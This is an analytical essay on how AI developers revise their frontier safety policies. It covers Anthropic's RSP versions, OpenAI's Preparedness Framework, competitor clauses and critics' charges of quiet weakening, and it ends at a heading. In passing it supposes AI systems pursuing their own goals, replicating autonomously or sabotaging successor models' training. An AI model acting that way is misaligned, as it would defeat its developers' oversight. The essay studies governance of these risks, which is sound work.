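# How AI companies revise their frontier safety policies, and the charge that they quietly weaken them

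## What the first policies said about their own revision, 2023–2024

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy that September, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one.

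All twelve companies reserved the right to change their policies, and some have done so often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, the ninth since 2023. Critics charge that some revisions quietly weakened earlier promises. Whether that charge is fair depends partly on what the companies originally promised about revising their policies.

### How an if-then commitment works

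METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should contain, starting with the abilities that would make it unsafe to keep building bigger models and the protections that would make it safe again. Together, these form an if-then commitment, in which the company commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold).

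In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at higher levels. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic chose bioweapons as the first danger to test for.

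Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that terrorist groups and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. The company could then deploy the model only if world-class experts tried, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, to get its help in causing a catastrophe and failed.

Anthropic promised to test for the threshold every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. It meant the tests to trigger while the model was still some way short of real danger. If a model triggered a test before the security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the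 most notable thing in the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic would investigate during the pause. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the containment measures were in place. If the test turned out to be far too cautious, Anthropic would write a new test, amend the policy and then resume training, so even the first policy allowed the company to end a pause through an amendment.

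The other two early policies followed the same logic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories, before and after safeguards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. If safeguards were not ready in time, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests, which made its commitment softer than Anthropic's.

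### The one element every policy has

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compared these three policies and found eight common elements. The last, "Updating Policies over Time", is an intention to revise the policy periodically as understanding of the risks and of good testing improves. METR's examples of what might change are new dangers to test for, better evaluations and mitigation plans, and more concrete commitments. These changes would all make a policy broader or more specific, and METR gave no example of a company deciding to do less.

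Of the passages METR quoted, only Anthropic's describes a procedure for revision or discusses loosening the policy. The Google DeepMind passage calls the framework "exploratory" and says it will "evolve substantially". The OpenAI passages admit that the risk levels are "speculative" and that the list of risk categories is almost certainly incomplete. METR did not quote OpenAI's rules for changing the document, which appear some pages later in the framework. Anthropic said it could "envisage a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

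METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies in its later editions, published in March and December 2025. In the March edition, an update provision was the only element present in all twelve policies. By the December edition, all twelve also had deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development, so more companies had reserved the right to revise their policy than had stated when they would stop development.

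METR barely changed its definition between editions, though in 2025 it added that policies come with "protocols detailing how this will be done". That is much truer of some companies than of others. Naver's entire passage on revision is one sentence about continuous updating. Two companies openly allowed for loosening their requirements. Magic, a developer of coding models, wrote that it might raise its threshold, with its board's approval and advice from outside experts, if evidence showed that more capable models were safe. Microsoft wrote that scientific advances might "remove the need for existing requirements".

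The December edition also quotes two sets of outside rules. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must attach a changelog to every framework update, describing how and why the framework changed. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework along with a justification.

An earlier promise to give reasons came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to publish safety frameworks. The text, which survives in an unofficial copy as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), says that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they are to be open about any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". The pledge is voluntary and has no deadline, so a company could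 keep it by explaining a change months afterwards. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published policies, lists six signatories that had not yet produced a framework and so had nothing to revise.

### Who could change what

The amending clauses of the first three policies differ a good deal more than METR's common label suggests.

| | Who approves a change | Public before it takes effect? | Reasons owed? |
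|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 (Anthropic) | Board of directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Only for an emergency loosening |
| Preparedness Framework, Beta (OpenAI) | The CEO or a delegate; the board may reverse | No such promise | Yes, but only inside the company |
| Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 (Google DeepMind) | Names nobody | No; "substantive revisions as appropriate" | No |
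| Seoul commitments | Left to each company | No | Yes, in public |

Anthropic promised to tell the public about changes but not to explain them. At OpenAI, any team that wanted a change had to submit the proposed wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. An internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the case and pass it to the CEO, with copies to the board. This procedure was more demanding than anything in Anthropic's clause, but OpenAI made no promise to show the documents to anyone beyond its board and staff. The CEO could also decide without the advisory group.

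Anthropic's clause also had a weakness. The board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust on policy changes but did not need its consent. The trust is a body of outside trustees who can choose some of the company's directors. In the LessWrong thread *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one reader doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check on Anthropic in practice.

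### Why revise, and why worry

In 2023 the companies had good reason to leave room for revision, because nobody had run a policy like this before and they openly acknowledged that much of it was guesswork. Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". Its test for whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own used five sample tasks. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders and expected them to change substantially. It also had not defined ASL-4, and promised only to do so before training its first ASL-3 model, so the policy could not work without amendment.

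Anthropic found more faults in its policy after a year of using it. Its running log of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review in which the company admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. It had used the extra time to draw out the model's abilities more fully, and it concluded that testing every three months encouraged rushed work. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks with better ones, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Holding a company to the letter of its first draft would sometimes have produced worse tests. METR had asked in 2023 that changes not be rushed or opaque, but it never asked for that kind of strictness.

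Unlike a party to a contract, the company can rewrite its promise without anyone else's agreement. This is a problem because some readers may have relied on the promise when they decided to work for the company or to leave it lightly regulated. An Anthropic employee acknowledged the problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in February 2026, when the company replaced its policy with a much-changed version 3.0. The employee wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

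The same post includes the stronger claim that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That seems a generous reading of version 1.0. The nearest wording is the emergency clause, which describes a rogue state on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, a very different situation from a competitor having laxer rules. A reader in 2023 would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop commitments because of ordinary competition.

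### How a promise gets looser

A company can require less of itself without deleting anything conspicuous. There are at least five ways to do it:

- It can raise a threshold, so that a model needs more dangerous abilities before any safeguard falls due. This is the change Magic reserved the right to make.
- It can leave the threshold alone and weaken the safeguard behind it. In May 2025 Anthropic edited a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.
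- It can test less often, or for fewer things. Anthropic's move from three months to six in October 2024 belongs here, whatever its merits.
- It can soften the verbs, turning "will" into "may" or "expect to". At the far end is a policy like xAI's, which in METR's December 2025 excerpt outlines procedures that the company "may utilize". It is hard to see how anyone could break that.
- It can add an exception. One kind is a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard depend on what rival developers do. Anthropic came close to ruling this out in a footnote in 2023: it might lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were already just as dangerous.

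Loosening a policy isn't always a betrayal, and a single edit can weaken a policy in some ways and improve it in others, as the longer testing interval did. To tell revisions apart, it helps to ask whether the company has now committed to less than before, whether it disclosed and explained the change, and whether it made the change just as the old rule was about to apply.

Comparing the old and new texts of a policy shows how the company's commitments have changed. This is a narrower question than whether the new policy is safer or wiser. A company that used to promise four rounds of tests a year and now promises two has loosened that commitment, even if the six-monthly tests are better. The comparison is easiest with a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked. Anthropic's log includes redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0.

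A company that revises its policy can post the new file without comment, list the changes in a changelog, or list them and give reasons. It can also list a change but misdescribe it. A loosening is quiet if the company leaves it out of the changelog or lists it as a minor edit or a clarification. A company that plainly discloses even a drastic weakening has not acted quietly, though people may still object to the decision itself.

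Timing is the hardest of the three to interpret. A company has the most to gain from loosening a rule in the weeks before that rule would delay a product, so a change made then looks bad. But test results also first show in those weeks whether the threshold was set in the wrong place, so a company acting in good faith might well make the change at the same time. Anthropic's 2023 procedure allowed for this situation, but required the company to confirm that the model was not close to the next level of risk, and to amend the policy, before resuming training.

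## The first revisions and the first accusations, October 2024 to December 2025

Anthropic revised its policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025, and OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. Both companies published lists of their changes, which anyone can check against the old and new texts. The lists include all but a few of the changes that loosened the policies, though both companies sometimes wrote "clarify" where they had weakened a commitment.

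### Anthropic's rewrite of October 2024

These are the main commitments that Anthropic loosened in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2:

| Version | Old commitment | New commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Full tests after six months of accumulated improvements |
| 2.0 | Tests that trigger a "6x buffer" short of the threshold | "Informal forecasts" of how later models will score |
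| 2.0 | Autonomous replication triggers ASL-3 | Autonomous replication is a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests in advance | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level |
| 2.1 | Security above ASL-3 expected for any model that automates AI research | Security above ASL-3 only for dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
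| 2.2, May 2025 | Controls against "most insider risk" | Controls against "basic insider risk" |

Anthropic published version 2.0 with a list of the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of its evaluations. These included best-of-N, in which testers collect many answers to the same question and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Testing without these techniques can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely and said it had begun to track such gaps.

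Anthropic had also not designed its tests in one domain to establish a safety margin. Version 1.0 called for tests that would trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Because Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, this margin should have kept any model from reaching that level between two rounds of tests. In that domain, Anthropic had instead relied on rough predictions, because its techniques could not give confident ones.

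Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It then responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between tests, and to the missing buffer by dropping the requirement for one. Anthropic made both changes openly, though moving a target after missing it looks bad. A buffer that nobody can measure doesn't protect anyone, but the policy lost a number that could have forced the company to stop, which an informal forecast that the next model will probably be fine can't do.

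In the same changelog, Anthropic explained that autonomous replication no longer triggered ASL-3 because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind were not dangerous enough. It also removed a promise that ASL-2 security would guard against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. The heading for this change is misleading because it begins with "Clarified", but Anthropic disclosed the removal in the entry itself.

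The rewrite added obligations too. Anthropic created a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research, set up an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and promised a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures. It also promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog.

The changelog for version 2.0 did not meet that standard, since Anthropic described only "the most notable changes" in it. Anthropic left out a change to its ASL-4 commitment. In 2023 it had promised to define that level before training its first ASL-3 model. In version 2.0 it promised to assess such a model against the forthcoming ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, which moved the deadline from training to release.

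### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic acknowledged the change in its next changelog, five and a half months later. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define each level's tests by the time it built models at the level below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to a threshold for bioweapons but far from one for AI research, so Anthropic would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

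That is a sensible account of how abilities develop, but the new promise is weaker. Anthropic could keep it by reviewing the list and changing nothing, whereas the old one required it to produce something specific by a deadline. One safety researcher worried at the time that the change was the first in a series of small edits through which the company could escape its earlier rules. Anthropic did add a higher threshold for weapons in the same version, covering models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program, but it left the ASL-4 safeguards for that threshold to "a future update".

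Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) also split the threshold for automating AI research into two. Under Version 2.0, a model would reach the single threshold either by doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security in both cases and expected to need more, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Under Version 2.1, a model that replaces the entry-level researcher needs ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. A model that dramatically accelerates progress, which Anthropic defined as fitting two years of average progress into one, needs at least ASL-4 security.

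The split made the security requirement firmer for the more dangerous ability and looser for the less dangerous one. Anthropic described the update as minor and clarifying. It disclosed the split, but the changelog did not mention that the company no longer expected to need stronger security for the less dangerous ability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* took effect on May 14, 2025, and changed one footnote. The main text of the ASL-3 security standard lists "internal employees" among the people Anthropic must stop from stealing a model's weights. In version 2.0, the footnote made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as employees working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 extends the exception to all "sophisticated" insiders.

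A sophisticated insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The exception therefore covers the employees best placed to steal a model, while the standard still applies to employees without this access.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its website, but it published a redline and gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the main danger at this level is large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights in any case. For automated AI research, Anthropic's concern was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

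The point about jailbreaks is plausible, but the one about numbers is weaker, because a single employee could give everyone an unguarded copy by leaking the weights online.

The timing drew attention to the edit. All of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 when version 2.2 took effect. Eight days later, on May 22, the company activated ASL-3 for the first time with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had narrowed the security standard just before first having to meet it. In the changelog, Anthropic gave reasons for narrowing the standard but not for doing so that month, so the changelog doesn't settle whether the company acted for convenience or in good faith.

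### What OpenAI tightened and what it dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), or Version 2, replaced the beta version on April 15, 2025. Several of its rules are stricter. It replaces the beta's one sentence on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful ends of its own, with a section that requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. Version 2 also covers significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called the attention to internal deployment "much better" than before in his critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025).

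OpenAI also lowered the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In the beta, a model could reach it by finding and exploiting serious flaws "across all software projects". In Version 2, it only has to do so in many well-defended critical systems. If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified any in 2025, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

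The threshold for AI research moved the other way. In the beta, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to halve the computing power needed for training. In Version 2, it must be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or have sped up progress fivefold for several months. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointed out that at that speed a new generation of models would arrive about every four weeks, so OpenAI would have built at least three generations before the second test could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

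Version 2's removal of persuasion from the tracked risks attracted more attention. The beta had rated a model High if it could persuade as well as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI said persuasion does not fit the framework, which it reserves for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

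Critics disagreed about this change. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said that downgrading deception was a mistake when models were growing more persuasive. An AI safety researcher who asked for anonymity told the same reporters the move was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Stein-Perlman also thought dropping persuasion was right, but Mowshowitz thought it was badly wrong, because people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the harm. OpenAI disclosed the change in both its changelog and its public announcement.

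OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, explaining in the changelog that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is hard to reconcile with the beta, which made Medium the highest level at which a model could be deployed. Version 2 instead requires High-capability models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The new rule is less of a retreat than some coverage suggested. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Mowshowitz called the new rule a large retreat from the old commitments, then conceded that it was "not a functional change", since both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once the company has made it safe enough.

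The old method of checking was also poor. OpenAI would rerun its danger tests on the model with safeguards switched on, but a model that refuses direct questions can pass those tests and still be jailbroken. OpenAI called the method "flawed". Still, Medium had a written definition for each risk, while "sufficiently minimize" has none.

### The competitor clause

Version 2 also introduced a competitor clause. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of risk, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and then meet these conditions:

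- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn in a statement that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions more than safety does. If each developer may lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

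OpenAI had defended the clause the day before in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presenting it as a response to a changing industry and listing its conditions. The reasoning is that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, withholding it does little to protect anyone. Some of OpenAI's sharper critics accepted this. Stein-Perlman called the section good, although he did not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards above a rival's. He thought a company with such a clause might find it easier to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to name the rival publicly and an outside party to confirm which company was being more careful. The clause lets OpenAI decide for itself whether it has met every condition.

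The clause loosens the policy, because the beta had no such exception. OpenAI's changelog entry for it reads "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", which understates the change, but OpenAI said plainly in the announcement that "we may adjust our requirements". Anthropic had given itself a similar option in a footnote to version 2.0.

### Adler's charge

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the most specific accusation. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X. He complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this off its list of changes.

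Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training on a narrow subject. A biologist with bad intentions might train a model on laboratory protocols and draw out abilities that ordinary questions would not reveal. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test base models and "also … fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place, to measure the worst case. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about the beta, also described the plan as fine-tuning models for dangerous capabilities and then testing them.

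In Version 2, OpenAI promises to test a model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It mentions fine-tuning only in brackets, as an example of how it will adapt its methods to the access it expects attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI rarely releases weights, so it no longer promises to test fine-tuned versions of most of its models. It may have to reassess a model if it starts to let customers fine-tune it, but even then Version 2 doesn't require it to test a fine-tuned version.

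The sixth of the changelog's twelve items covers this part of the framework. OpenAI described the change as providing "more detail" on its methods and making clear that it "will consider a range of techniques". Fine-tuning is not mentioned in any of the twelve items or in the public announcement. Adler was right that OpenAI had dropped a commitment and had not told its readers. However, OpenAI introduced the list as "key changes", so it never claimed the list was complete. Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on it for that reason.

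Goldman and Kahn reported the accusation without a reply from OpenAI. The company could have argued that attackers who reach a model only through its servers, and can't fine-tune it there, can't produce the worst case that the old tests measured. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them freely. OpenAI had said in the beta that tests without safeguards would guide how well it protected its models from theft, so the old tests were useful even for models it never meant to release.

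Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI had never followed the part of the promise about fine-tuning. If so, the deletion in Version 2 made the document more accurate without changing how the company tested its models. It would also make OpenAI's failure to list the deletion in the changelog worse, because an entry would have drawn attention to a promise the company had not kept.

Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests are necessary, and said he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated.

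The changelog also omits a change to audits that is at least as important. In the beta, OpenAI said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results. In Version 2, it says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants it and suitable ones are available. OpenAI did list a less important retreat in the changelog, the end of its yearly safety drills. Stein-Perlman called the new wording on audits "weaker but more honest" because, in his view, OpenAI had ignored the old wording too.

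### Why vague promises are hard to break

Adler could prove his case because the beta used a specific phrase that Version 2 lacks. Most of a frontier safety policy doesn't allow that kind of proof. To show that a company has loosened a commitment, a critic has to find something that the old text ruled out and the new text allows. That is easy when three months becomes six, but nobody can say what "sufficiently minimize" rules out, so a critic couldn't show that a later phrase such as "adequately reduce" rules out less.

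Stein-Perlman made a similar complaint about the High threshold for biological weapons, which a model reaches when it gives "novices" meaningful help. OpenAI does not say whether that means one novice in ten thousand or all of them. It could switch from one reading to the other without any change appearing in a redline. Under Anthropic's policy, the company resolves unintentional ambiguities in the text by following the judgment of its chief executive or of the officer in charge of the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update.

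This also means that precise companies are easier to embarrass. Anthropic could be three days late only because it had set itself a deadline.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve companies' frameworks against criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The results suggest that many of the frameworks are vague. Even a company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would score only 52%, by the study's calculation. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a poor document may still take good precautions. But a framework with a low score contains few firm commitments that a later version could visibly weaken.

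Coggins and colleagues examined only Version 2, sorting its provisions by whether they require, encourage, allow or forbid an action, and concluded that the framework does not guarantee any particular mitigation. The rules on who decides support that conclusion, because the chief executive still has the final say on every release, which in OpenAI's words includes "accepting any residual risks". If a future version let the chief executive release a High-capability model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could fairly tell critics that Version 2 had never clearly prevented it.

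## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February to July 2026

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on February 24, 2026, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company had called the old policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version drops that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

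### What Anthropic removed and added

For each of four capability thresholds, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Some of its own former obligations have moved to the industry list. Version 2.1 required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Version 3.0 instead recommends that developers protect such a model to roughly the standard of Security Level 4, which the research institute RAND designed to stop theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plan at that threshold includes ambitious security research, fuller logs of its AI development and more systematic tests of how its models behave.

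Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and promises to maintain or improve them, whatever other companies do.

The main addition is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research-automation threshold, and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. In February none of Anthropic's models required outside review, though the company was already running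 trials of the process.

Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. It has met several goals so far. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before the target date. The goal was for the system to match or beat everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find.

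### The timing

On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case about misaligned goals, but Version 3.0 has neither the threshold nor that requirement.

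Anthropic had little to gain from changing this threshold, though it looks as if the company moved it just before crossing it. Anthropic had activated the required ASL-3 security nine months earlier. On the day of the change, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it didn't want to rely on its own judgment that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment when the next threshold was about to make it very burdensome to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers by then without a pause that might last years or something equally drastic. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic concluded in November that it had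 met its revised research-automation threshold.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic set out what remains of the commitment in Appendix A of the new policy:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer has a significant lead |
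| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the rewrite, and it promises no delay there. The second row applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so a single careless company would release Anthropic from it. The evidence also has to be "clear" or "strong", and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

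OpenAI's competitor clause starts from the opposite end, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards until a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

### Would pausing alone make things worse?

Anthropic argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that stopped would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead.

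The starting point holds for some dangers more than others. If people can already get help with a known bioweapon from a rival's model, Anthropic's restraint protects few people. But a model that secretly sabotages the training of its successors is dangerous inside the company that runs it, so that company's precautions matter even if its rivals take none. The most capable model in the world also creates risks that no competitor has created yet. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it promises to delay when it has a clear lead.

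The effect of a lone pause on the race is harder to judge, because no leading developer has tried one. Anthropic wrote that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance group GovAI, thought that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Karnofsky expected it to look like a false alarm, because a company can become unable to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous.

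Anthropic calls this gap the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. It then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade governments, but it does not show that going without one is safe, because nobody knows how dangerous the models are.

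The claim about safety research is the weakest part of the argument. A company that paused could keep studying its existing models, though it would lose revenue and couldn't study the newest abilities. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and any competitor could say the same about itself.

Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to build the higher safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that calls Security Level 5 "currently not possible", but the standard that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation is Level 4. The quotation doesn't show that Level 4 is impossible, so the case for dropping it depends on how much time and money it would take, as Karnofsky's version of the argument does.

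In a footnote to version 2.0 of the old policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund considered keeping the pause commitment and relying on this exception when needed, but rejected the idea because it would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it better to drop the commitment openly than to keep one that Anthropic wouldn't follow.

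That is a fair point about honesty, but the rewrite also changed the starting position. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if others were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund added that a company with this diagnosis should push harder for regulation, since only rules that bind everyone would solve the problem. Anthropic's chief executive has since done some of that by proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

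### Karnofsky's defence and the people who relied on the promise

Karnofsky's first defence was that the policy had always allowed revision, even of key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a generous reading of the 2023 version, but it is accurate from October 2024, when Anthropic added the footnote about competitors. METR had recommended a similar exception in 2023, on the condition that the company tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic changed the policy before it needed the exception, so it did not have to make either disclosure. Karnofsky did not think the risk from current models was high.

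Karnofsky also argued that rigid promises had distorted Anthropic's safety work. He credited the old policy with making the company's models much harder to jailbreak, because that took cooperation from teams with other priorities. He thought its effect on security was more mixed, because it had focused attention on the theft of model weights, perhaps drawing it away from duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. The ASL-4 goals were so daunting that staff could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far off. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a less binding policy is dishonorable.

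Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had relied on the old promises. Karnofsky's argument doesn't really answer this objection, because those people have lost something even if the new policy is better. Karnofsky did accept that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund also criticized the company for failing to correct that impression.

Their overall verdict was mixed. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they remained worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its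 own progress, and suggested promises it could have made alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

### An open loosening with some quiet ones inside it

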